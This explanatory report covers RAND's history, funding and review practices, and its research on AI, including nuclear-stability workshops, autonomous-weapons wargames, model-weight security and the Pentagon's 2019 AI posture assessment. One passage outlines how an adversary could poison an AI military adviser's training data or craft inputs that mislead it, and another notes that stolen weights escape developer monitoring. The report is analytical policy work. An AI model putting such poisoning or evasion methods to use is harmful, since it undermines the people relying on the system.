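# RAND's research on artificial intelligence and emerging technology

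## What RAND is and how its research is commissioned

RAND is an American nonprofit that researches public policy for governments and other clients. It is based in Santa Monica, California, has offices in Europe and Australia, employs nearly 2,000 people, and runs a graduate school of public policy. Its research covers health, education, employment, infrastructure, national security and technology. About 70% of its revenue comes from US federal agencies, according to the fiscal 2025 figures in RAND's *How We're Funded*. RAND states that it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes", yet many of its reports end in specific recommendations. The statement makes more sense as a promise that these recommendations come from the evidence and not from a party or a paying client.

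In September 1945 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, and Franklin Collbohm, an executive at the Douglas Aircraft Company, shared a worry that demobilization would scatter the researchers the government had gathered for the war. Within weeks the Air Forces gave Douglas a contract for long-range studies of future weapons, under the name Project RAND, a contraction of "research and development". The project's best-known early report, from May 1946, set out a preliminary design for an artificial satellite, eleven years before Sputnik. Because Douglas was now advising a service that bought its aircraft, its executives feared trouble over future hardware contracts, and in May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, with starting capital from the Ford Foundation.

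### The four federally funded centers

The old Air Force contract continues as one of RAND's four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which private organizations run for federal agencies under long-term arrangements. The official reason for having them is that some lasting needs for research or analysis "cannot be met as effectively by government or other private-sector resources", according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*. The agency gets a standing staff who know its problems, and the center gets access that an ordinary contractor lacks. RAND's page for Japanese readers lists access to government and supplier data, classified and proprietary information, personnel and facilities. In exchange, the center must avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully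 to its sponsor, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*.

RAND lists the Defense Department as the sponsor of three of its four centers. On its pages, RAND now also uses the name "Department of War" for the department.

- Project AIR FORCE works for the Air Force on strategy, forces, technology and management.
- The Arroyo Center, founded in 1982, does the same kind of work for the Army.
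- The National Defense Research Institute serves the Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies, the Navy and the Marine Corps.
- The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center serves the Department of Homeland Security, on subjects that run from border management to cybersecurity.

All four produce studies and analysis only. That sets them apart from FFRDCs such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which develops and builds technology. Of the ten FFRDCs that the Defense Department supports, five do studies and analysis, and RAND runs three of those five. (The department dates Project AIR FORCE to 1948, when RAND left Douglas; RAND counts from 1946.)

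RAND writes that agencies continually assess the centers and put them up for competition, but it is unclear how much competition RAND faces for this work. When the Air Force renewed its arrangement in 2016, for up to $231.3 million over five years, the contracting news site GovConWire reported a sole-source award, meaning that the Air Force invited no rival bids (Edwards 2016). The purpose of an FFRDC is a long and secure relationship with its sponsor, so this is not a sign of wrongdoing. But RAND's independence from its largest sponsors therefore depends on professional habits and disclosure rules, and hardly at all on distance from those sponsors.

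### Who picks the question

Most RAND studies start with a problem brought by a client, such as a federal agency, a state government or a foundation. RAND then designs a project to address it. RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". The client pays for the study, and the client's question sets its scope.

In independently initiated research, RAND picks the question itself and pays from gifts and its own funds. It reserves this money for subjects "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support". The practice is much older than the current interest in AI. When the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, was taking effect, RAND used such money to track public reaction to the law by surveying the same people repeatedly. More recently, gifts paid for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their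 models from theft. Gifts also help RAND publish work such as *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, a formal model of the demand for AI capability.

The source of funding can affect what RAND studies. A military sponsor asks about the military's problems, so a danger that no agency has yet taken responsibility for may go unstudied until someone offers money that isn't tied to a particular question. Donors have interests too and choose which fields to fund. RAND's list of funders separates unrestricted gifts from directed ones, which are given for a specific purpose.

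Access to official information differs as well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which did not come out of one of the four centers, drew on interviews with 32 experts and on written sources such as academic papers, security companies' reports and official documents. Six of the 32 were government specialists in information security, so the study had some contact with official knowledge, but through interviews rather than an agency's files.

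RAND publishes most of its research free on its website, but it also does classified work and maintains a portal, open only to Air Force personnel, for draft reports and papers not cleared for release. The website therefore probably includes most of RAND's donor-funded AI research but a smaller share of the AI research commissioned by the military.

### Review before publication

RAND reviews its own reports. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* date from 1997, and the latest revision, from 2022, rests on six principles: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. The principles are broad, but project teams and reviewers apply the standards at three specific stages: when a project starts, while it is under way, and when a draft is finished. RAND's *Research Integrity* adds conflict-of-interest screening for each project and requires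 RAND to disclose who paid for a published study.

*Securing AI Model Weights* shows how the last stage works in practice. The team published an interim version in 2023. Two peer reviewers then criticized the final report: Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND. RAND published it in 2024 and issued a lightly corrected version that June. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues published a companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended the same approach from the models to the techniques and know-how behind them. In the study's notice, RAND promises "rigorous peer review" for all its research reports, and in the acknowledgments it thanks Vermeer again, along with Michael Sulmeyer.

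At an academic journal, by contrast, an editor who does not employ the authors chooses the reviewers, usually keeps their names secret, and can reject the paper. At RAND, the authors' employer is also the publisher. RAND helpfully prints the reviewers' names, so readers can look them up and judge whether they know the subject. Using the same colleague to review two related reports provides continuity but loses a fresh perspective. RAND's review is a real check on errors of fact and method, but a weaker one on assumptions that the whole institution shares. In *Publication Withdrawn*, RAND also reserves the right to withdraw a published study that falls short of its standards, "in exceedingly rare cases".

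### Reports, papers, testimony and commentary

RAND publishes several kinds of document, and they deserve different amounts of trust. It is therefore often wrong to write "RAND found" about a document just because it carries the RAND name.

Research reports carry the most weight. They present findings, describe methods and go through the review just described, but they express their authors' views. RAND prints a notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors, so a RAND report for the Army is not a statement of Army policy. Researchers use working papers to circulate results and collect criticism before formal review. The 2023 interim version of *Securing AI Model Weights* was a working paper, and the 2024 report supersedes it where the two differ.

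Expert insights are shorter papers that RAND labels as perspectives on a timely policy issue. They mostly offer informed argument and seldom contain new data. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), for example, six contributors consider how a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, might affect relations between states.

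Testimony is even further from research. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a senior RAND researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence poses five hard problems for national security. Footnotes to his published testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), state that the opinions are "the author's alone" and that testimony "is not a research publication". Mitre drew the text from an expert insights paper that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published a month earlier, so the two documents make the same argument.

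Commentary, the opinion articles that RAND staff write for newspapers and for RAND's own site, ranks lowest. On a page archived in 2012, RAND called these pieces "the analyses of the authors, and not of RAND itself". RAND takes no outside submissions for its site, according to a note under its commentary *AI Can Now Design Viruses. We Need Biosecurity Guardrails Now*. A RAND commentary is therefore written by a RAND researcher who may know the subject very well, but RAND as an institution does not endorse its conclusion.

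### Artificial intelligence at RAND in the 1950s and 1960s

RAND counts its early contributions to computing and artificial intelligence among the things it is best known for. In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND, with Herbert Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and a RAND consultant, created the Logic Theorist, which historians often call the first AI program. It looked for proofs in symbolic logic by working backward from the statement to be proved toward axioms and theorems it already had. Trying every possible path would have taken far too long, so it used rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones. Running on JOHNNIAC, a computer RAND had built for itself, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. RAND also issued a famous critique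 of the field, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (December 1965), by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been a RAND consultant in 1964. "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" argues that work on game playing, translation and problem solving, including Newell and Simon's, had stalled after quick early success. Dreyfus's explanation was that people rely on abilities that step-by-step programs lacked, such as tolerating ambiguity, keeping a vague awareness of the whole situation, and telling what is essential from what is incidental. He concluded that early gains on easy problems were no evidence that the hard ones would yield, just as the alchemists' real skill with chemicals had not brought them closer to making gold. The paper came out in a series whose cover note assigned the views to the author, and Dreyfus later expanded the paper into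 the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

### Frontier AI, model weights and compute

RAND's recent work concerns a kind of AI that was not available to Newell or Dreyfus. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five coauthors, defines three terms that recur in this work.

Frontier AI means models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, as GPT-4 has. A law or security plan that uses the term "frontier models" therefore covers different systems from one year to the next.

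Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these together with its weights to predict the next piece of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. The final weights are stored in a file, which for GPT-4 was reportedly terabytes in size. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. This happened in March 2023, when the weights of a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers spread across the internet, and Meta could not get them back.

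Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. People measure it in chips or in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. Training GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand GPU-years, where one GPU-year is a single graphics chip working for a year, at a reported cost of $78 million. Running a finished model costs far less. Nevo and his coauthors put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The gap between the two costs explains much of what RAND has studied since, because a thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training, and a government that controls the supply of advanced chips can make training hard for a rival.

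Six cases follow. The first two, on AI and nuclear war and on the Pentagon's readiness for AI, are in defense, RAND's traditional field. The other four cover frontier AI, specifically the theft of model weights, biological misuse, chip controls and planning for AGI. Most of that work came from the center that RAND built after 2022. The cases let a reader compare research that a client ordered with research that RAND chose, and compare methods such as expert workshops and controlled experiments. The report then covers two disputes, over RAND staff's part in the 2023 executive order on AI and over the philanthropic money behind the frontier work, because both affect how far a reader should trust the research in these cases.

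## Studies of AI and nuclear war, 2018 to 2020

RAND has studied nuclear deterrence since the early Cold War, and its researchers were studying how AI would affect deterrence several years before RAND had a center for frontier AI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considered whether AI could make a nuclear war more likely by 2040. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight coauthors, draws on a wargame in which both sides used autonomous weapons. The game was a conventional conflict between two nuclear powers, China and the United States. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) examined the ethics of military AI. Of the three, only Geist and Lohn's study addresses nuclear weapons directly.

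### Strategic stability and second-strike forces

A nuclear power deters attack by convincing its rivals that it could retaliate even after a surprise strike. The weapons meant to survive and retaliate are called second-strike forces. Missiles in fixed silos once served this purpose, but silos became vulnerable as missiles grew more accurate, so nuclear powers came to rely on submarines and on missile launchers that move by road or rail. Russia and China depend heavily on the mobile launchers. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to destroy because an attacker does not know where they are.

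Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to build up arms rapidly. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders do not want to look weak and may escalate by accident. Arms race stability concerns a period of years, and holds when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit. A measure that helps with one can harm another. For example, a threat of huge automatic retaliation is ideal against a surprise attack, but it could turn a misunderstanding into a war during a crisis, when leaders move nuclear forces around as signals and mistakes are likely.

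### Tracking systems that only have to look effective

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with participants kept anonymous. In Santa Monica, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, filled in the military details of four imagined futures: a Russia with a large lead in strategic weapons, a China with an arsenal equal to the American and Russian ones, a Pakistan that had stopped an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons, and a collapsing North Korean regime that had lashed out at its neighbors. They then looked for AI applications that nuclear states might want. The workshop started with politics because the organizers thought the future balance of power would be easier to predict than AI. A second group of 19, in San Francisco, included prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. The last group, 15 people in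 Arlington, Virginia, discussed what to do about the problems raised in the first two workshops. It included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

The argument that came out of these meetings starts with the work of finding hidden weapons. People must analyze huge numbers of images and combine data from many sensors, and AI is getting better at both tasks. If one state uses AI to improve its tracking, its rival cannot tell how well the new system works or be sure that the state will never use it, even if the state has no intention of doing so. The rival's cautious responses are all dangerous. It can build more missiles, prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, or, in a crisis, fire before it loses them. It may also give way in a crisis, which is one reason states want the capability.

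None of this requires the tracking system to work. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective capability "might be even more dangerous than one that already works", because it works just well enough to add to uncertainty. Lohn and Geist (2018) made a similar point for a wider audience in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, a short article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

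Geist and Lohn's main example of a state acting on such fears is Russia. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a slide describing Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone with an enormous warhead that would steer itself past American defenses. Russia had also planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it seems to have changed course because it worried about American threats to the mobile launchers. It is now building a new silo-based missile, Sarmat, that would probably have to be launched during an attack to survive it. These cases support the claim that fear of a capability can change a state's arsenal, but Geist and Lohn acknowledge that they are weaker evidence about AI in particular, since American missile defense also worried the Russians.

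Destroying a mobile missile launcher is harder than feared, because even if an attacker knew exactly where it was, it could drive away while the weapon was in flight. Geist and Lohn draw on a RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers that accounts for sensors, image processing, weapon speed and blast radius. Covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine-launched Trident missile ten minutes away, or five 100-kiloton ones. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it with one or two warheads, and at a range of a few minutes even conventional weapons might be enough. An attacker would therefore have to base its weapons close to the launchers, where the other side would see them. The paper's most concrete proposal is a verifiable agreement to keep such weapons a set distance away, which would restrict missiles rather than software. RAND had not published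 the model, though, so outsiders could not check these numbers.

### What the experts disagreed about

Most workshop participants thought AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how and why. In San Francisco, a subgroup of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could find and target an enemy's launchers. A subgroup that included a leading AI researcher doubted this, arguing that the enemy could fool the system.

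Geist and Lohn sort the opinions into three camps. Complacents think that the data are too thin and the problems too complex for AI to change much, for instance because it would never reliably tell real launchers from decoys. Alarmists think AI will either make existing forces vulnerable or lead rivals to fear that it will, and some would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. Subversionists concentrate on how easily an enemy can trick AI. A state that knows how to hide its launchers from an enemy's AI has less to fear, but one that thinks it can hide a first strike might be tempted to launch one. Geist and Lohn warn that their participants from the AI field were probably more interested in safety than most engineers, so the workshops may have had too few Complacents.

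The names are a little unfair to the Complacents, who have the best answer to the technical half of the argument. They don't address the half about perception, but if a tracking system is destabilizing whether it works or fails, it is hard to say what evidence would count against that claim.

One way to test this fear is to vary what people believe about a rival's AI and see whether they behave differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, did roughly this in early 2023. For *Algorithmic Stability*, it ran a randomized trial in which players with at least ten years of national security experience went through a simulated crisis between nuclear powers, and it varied how much they knew about the rival's use of AI. It found that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to affect how risky the players thought escalation was. This is evidence against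 the broad fear that a rival's AI is alarming in itself. But the games varied AI across a rival's whole national security system, so they provide weaker evidence about the specific threat of AI being used to find the other side's missiles.

### AI as an adviser

An AI system can affect a decision about nuclear war without being connected to the launchers, because leaders may take its advice. Geist and Lohn based their forecast on AI's progress in games. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had just beaten the world champion at Go, and its developers were moving on to StarCraft, a computer game with armies, supplies and hidden information. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might outplay people in at least some stages of a military wargame, and that commanders who had seen this would give its suggestions at least as much weight as a human adviser's.

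That trust might be misplaced. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so an AI adviser would have no real examples to train on, although simulations may help and human advisers have the same handicap. An adversary would also want the adviser to fail, whereas everyone who uses AI for navigation or scheduling wants it to succeed. The adversary could hack the system or corrupt its training data, perhaps by behaving in peacetime in ways that set a false precedent. It could also find inputs that mislead the finished system, such as a particular pattern of force movements. Researchers have fooled image classifiers in a similar way, using changes too small for a person to see and without access to the system. The larger worry with an AI adviser is that its owner will overrate it, while with a tracking system the worry is that a rival will.

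In 2020 James Johnson, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, went further, arguing that decision aids would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they would replace human empathy, creativity and intuition. Geist and Lohn are less sure, since a proven adviser could reduce human error, and human judgment has also been poor in some crises. Workshop participants disagreed about whether leaders would listen to a machine at all, and they thought opinion divided by age, with younger people more comfortable with the idea. Some held that nuclear matters should stay strictly under human control, and others called that unrealistic. Johnson's claim is hard to accept in its general form, since much depends on whether the system replaces a person's judgment or adds a second opinion to it.

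### How AI could steady deterrence

The best argument that AI could be stabilizing is that it might reduce false alarms. In 1983 a fault in the Soviet early warning system produced false reports of an American attack. In a tense moment, such a report might lead officials to order retaliation. Better warning would make a state less likely to retaliate by mistake while keeping its threat to retaliate credible. Geist and Lohn accept this, but add that a state confident in its ability to predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

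Threats of surprise attack would also lose their force if better intelligence made it impossible to prepare one in secret. Allies who could see more would need less reassurance from the United States, which could then keep a smaller arsenal and worry its rivals less. But this works only if all sides have similar intelligence and benign intentions, and officials have good reason to trust the system. If intelligence were unequal, the state with worse intelligence would feel more exposed than before. These conditions are demanding, and the rivals who most need reassurance are the least likely to meet them.

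Geist and Lohn also raise the idea of sharing an AI adviser's algorithm with the adversary. Each side would then know how the other's adviser would react, which would make miscalculation much less likely. An adversary might use this knowledge to push right up to the threshold for escalation, but Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume an enemy will obtain the algorithm anyway and should build an adviser that stays safe even then. They expect the greatest danger just after a new capability arrives, while it is still unreliable and no one understands its limits.

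The participants were mostly skeptical of arms control for AI itself. Some thought it would take extreme steps, such as interning AI researchers. In San Francisco, several AI researchers disagreed, predicting that hardware would become the bottleneck and that the small number of factories making graphics chips might make control possible. Many others there doubted this in 2017, but chip controls have since become a large part of RAND's work.

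RAND funded the project as independently initiated research and published it as an expert insights paper. Readers can infer little about the odds from the number of workshop participants who agreed on a point. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because they thought such a system would either save or destroy humanity, making nuclear strategy a side issue. RAND's later games about AGI cover what they left out.

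### A wargame with autonomous weapons

Geist and Lohn's argument is about what leaders might think, whereas Wong's team watched players make decisions in a game. The game is set in a future where China is the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it, and everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at machine speed.

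A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy foundation, describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

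Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

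Wong had thought that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. In the interview she said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems.

Wong and colleagues use this to distinguish who makes the decisions from who is physically present. When people decide and machines do most of the fighting, a side has time to think and loses few lives, so it has less reason to retaliate. When machines decide and people do the fighting, mistakes happen faster and kill more people. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement. China was closer to the second because it relied on AI for many decisions but still had a crewed submarine at sea. The disadvantage of the more cautious arrangement was that China kept the initiative and largely determined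 when the conflict escalated.

The team also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down. They mostly recommended further work: revising deterrence theory, assessing how likely new weapons and operating concepts are to cause escalation, and running more wargames.

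Wong makes the modest and fair claim that games bring up possibilities nobody had listed in advance. A single game cannot show how likely a possibility is, because other players might have made other choices. It also cannot separate the effect of relying on AI from other causes, because China differed from its opponents both in its reliance on AI and in its aims, and it was the side trying to change the status quo.

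The game is better evidence about misunderstanding, and about the low threshold for attacking unmanned targets, than about machine speed. Wong's team concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the players had time to choose at the steps that mattered most, and Japan and the United States sank the submarine deliberately. The one-ship blockade puzzled the Americans, who did not understand the machine's reasoning. China had less reason to hold back from attacking unmanned ships and aircraft, and may not have expected so strong a response.

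Burgess Laird, one of Wong's coauthors, discussed the same problem in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a RAND commentary on future confrontations between the United States and Russia.

### Human control

The wargame raises a question about human control, because each side has a reason to give its weapons more freedom if keeping control of them means losing the initiative. Morgan and colleagues treat control as an ethical matter in a RAND report subtitled *Ethical Concerns in an Uncertain World*. They survey the technologies called AI, consider what armed forces could gain from them, and assess the ethical, operational and strategic risks. They also compare the military AI programs and policy positions of the United States, China and Russia. The comparison matters to the ethics because a government is less likely to accept limits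 on its own weapons if it expects a rival to ignore them.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Analysts usually describe control by the operator's place in the decision. With a person "in the loop", the machine waits for approval. With a person "on the loop", it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the person "out of the loop", it acts alone. Speed often constrains the choice. A ship's missile defense or a program that blocks cyberattacks may have to respond before anyone could approve. A logistics system or a drone that circles while it searches for a target usually leaves time for a person to decide.

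Putting a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article argues that an operator who cannot understand why a system recommends something can only follow the recommendation. Geist and Lohn's adviser raises the same problem at a higher level of command. Still, governments have often wanted a person to make the final decision. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders reportedly considered a system that would launch their surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with them after an attack. They seem to have chosen a version called Perimetr instead, which passed launch authority to field commanders and still required a human decision.

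*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a later dissertation from RAND's graduate school, uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely, partly by improving a side's chances of success and partly by lowering the economic cost of fighting. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how leaders weigh gains and costs, but it raises a concern that Wong's game did not address, that leaders might start a war on purpose because it has become cheaper.

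The other study concerns rules for drones and unmanned vessels. Experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refuses or breaks them (Breaking Defense, 2024). They thought unilateral rules were the best way to reduce accidents and unwanted escalation. If they are right, some limits on machines are worth keeping without a treaty, which weakens the argument that restraint only helps the other side. But this is the judgment of players in a game, and it applies more easily to navigation than to decisions about when to shoot.

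### Games and studies since 2020

Many have responded to Wong's call for more games, and the results do not all point toward escalation. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a Taiwan crisis game played by two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and one by AI. The human-led council acted aggressively early. It sent escorts to take ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war, although it decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu. China backed down against this council but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI-led council, which was more cautious.

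Caution can also fail if an opponent reads it as weakness. Most of the worry about military AI is that it will escalate when people would not, but here the human council acted more provocatively and avoided the war. There was only one run against each council, so the result is as anecdotal as Wong's, but it gives some reason to doubt that less escalatory always means safer.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) had a much larger sample of people, with 107 national security experts playing a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers compared the experts' choices with those of language models simulating the players, and reported differences in behavior. Those differences matter to anyone who hopes to use models as cheap substitutes for human players, or as advisers that would judge a crisis as experienced officials do.

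The way a game is set up may matter as much as the model that plays it. In *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, analysts put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Earlier studies had led the analysts to expect escalation, but the models found ways to avoid war, even after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third test, the analysts stopped letting that side choose its own aims and told it to settle the dispute on its terms. Critics writing in War on the Rocks about the wider use of such experiments argue that they provide data on the models and not on how people behave in crises. This seems right, and it limits what the experiments can show about Geist and Lohn's main concern, which is how human leaders react to a rival's machines. The experiments are more useful for judging whether a model would make a trustworthy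 adviser.

RAND's later work has mostly been broader in scope. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in fights between companies of American and opposing troops. They did not address deterrence. In *Disrupting Deterrence*, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, including Geist, examined how eight emerging technologies would affect both American deterrence and the stability of relations between rivals. Outside RAND, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes the more radical claim that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. This goes well beyond the evidence from the games, in which players still made threats, read signals and backed down for familiar reasons.

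In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) list issues that they think governments must deal with urgently, but they call their finding of "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects one of the most important in the study. They say their ranking of the issues should be revised as better evidence comes in.

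## The assessment of the Pentagon's AI that Congress ordered

The wargames in the last section imagined armed forces that already had capable AI. Whether the US military could get such AI and use it widely is a more practical question. Congress put it to the Pentagon in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018. In Section 238 of the act, Congress required the secretary of defense to coordinate the department's work on AI and to name a senior official to lead it. In Section 238(e), it gave that official one year to study the past, present and future of AI, consult experts in government, universities and business, and report to the defense committees. The study had to include:

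- a review of advances in AI that mattered to the armed forces, and of the department's competitiveness in the field;
- recommendations the department could act on soon, about organizing itself for AI, recruiting and keeping talented people, and making good use of research money and commercial progress;
- recommendations on department-wide data standards and on incentives for sharing training data;
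- recommendations on working with other agencies;
- recommendations for new laws, including on funding.

Congress assigned the assessment to the department and did not mention RAND. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked the National Defense Research Institute, one of RAND's FFRDCs, for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). Shanahan was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department had created six months earlier to spread AI through the armed forces. The department did not make him the senior official that the act called for until October 2019, after RAND had finished its interviews. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues published the results that December in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

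On January 11, 2019, RAND staff met the congressional aides who had drafted the section, and the aides narrowed the task. They wanted the study of "competitiveness" to examine whether the department was set up to build and buy AI, not to compare the United States with China and Russia. RAND's study therefore offers no view on whether the United States is ahead of other countries. The aides already had plenty of reports on possible military uses of AI and thought some "myth busting" would be more useful. They also wanted a method that would work for other technologies later. The JAIC excluded ethics because the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, was already writing ethical principles.

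The JAIC commissioned the study, which assessed the JAIC itself and mainly recommended strengthening it. Breaking Defense cautioned readers about this when it covered the study. RAND did criticize its sponsor, and it based much of its case for a strong central office on interviews in industry, though several of those companies sell to the Pentagon. But RAND left other ways of governing AI for further study, so it never really tested its recommendation against the alternatives.

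### Interviews, case studies and six dimensions

The team held 102 interviews between February and September 2019. Fifty-nine were in the Defense Department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. The industry interviews covered technology firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, four large defense contractors, and two consulting firms. RAND also included three investment banks and two hospitals because it saw similarities to the Pentagon. Banks use AI for many different purposes, and hospitals have long relied on a mix of computer systems from different contractors.

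Interviewers varied their questions and did not record the conversations, so the totals show how widely RAND looked but are weak evidence of how many people held a given view. The team did not interview national laboratories or other FFRDCs. The study lists interviews with only one of the combatant commands, which direct military operations. That was Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The study therefore has better information about the offices that develop and buy AI than about the people who would fight with it.

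RAND also wrote six historical case studies of how the department had handled earlier technologies. They cover its history with AI, its software development, its cyber forces, the "offset strategy" of the 1970s, drones, and Big Safari, an Air Force program known for buying equipment quickly. The offset strategy was meant to use American electronics to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. It produced stealth aircraft and GPS, but Assault Breaker, a plan to destroy tanks with precision weapons, mostly failed. It needed several unproven technologies and close cooperation between the Army and the Air Force. RAND concluded that even experts could not tell in advance which projects would work. The team chose the cases by asking colleagues for suggestions and did not compare them systematically, so the studies are more useful as warnings than as tests of a theory.

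A fourth part of the assessment, a review of the department's AI spending, is in an annex that RAND has not released publicly. Outsiders can read the conclusions about organization and data but cannot see how the money was divided.

RAND organized its evidence under six dimensions:

- Organization covers strategy, funding, and who has authority over what.
- Advancement covers research, prototypes and testing.
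- Adoption covers buying and maintaining the technology, and changing doctrine to make use of it.
- Innovation covers the department's internal culture and its ability to bring in outside ideas.
- Data covers records, the rules for using them, and the computing needed to process them.
- Talent covers recruiting, keeping and promoting skilled people.

RAND gave no numerical grades and judged the department "significantly challenged" on all six, so it is hard to tell from the verdict alone which problem was worst.

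### Why business uses should come first

RAND compared military uses of AI on four factors: how far the user controls the surroundings, how much data and computing power is available, how quickly the system must answer, and how bad a failure would be. It then sorted them into three overlapping groups. Enterprise AI helps run the organization, for example by managing personnel files, finances or health records. Operational AI works in combat, as in the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems. Mission-support AI falls between the two. The main example, Project Maven, uses machine learning to help analysts in the United States get through drone video from a war zone.

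Tasks that look the same to a user can need very different technology. RAND gave the example of image recognition. In 2019, software could easily recognize cats in web pictures at a desk in the Pentagon, but it might not have been able to recognize missile launchers in satellite images during a battle. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, was fragile and easy to fool, and it usually needed large sets of labeled examples, which might not exist for a battlefield. Commercial systems also needed frequent retraining and relied on a connection to distant computers, which troops in the field might not have.

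Commercial developers had also been working toward a different goal. A search engine does well if it has high precision, meaning that most of its results are relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers cares more about recall, the share of the real launchers that the system finds, and will accept some false alarms to find more of them.

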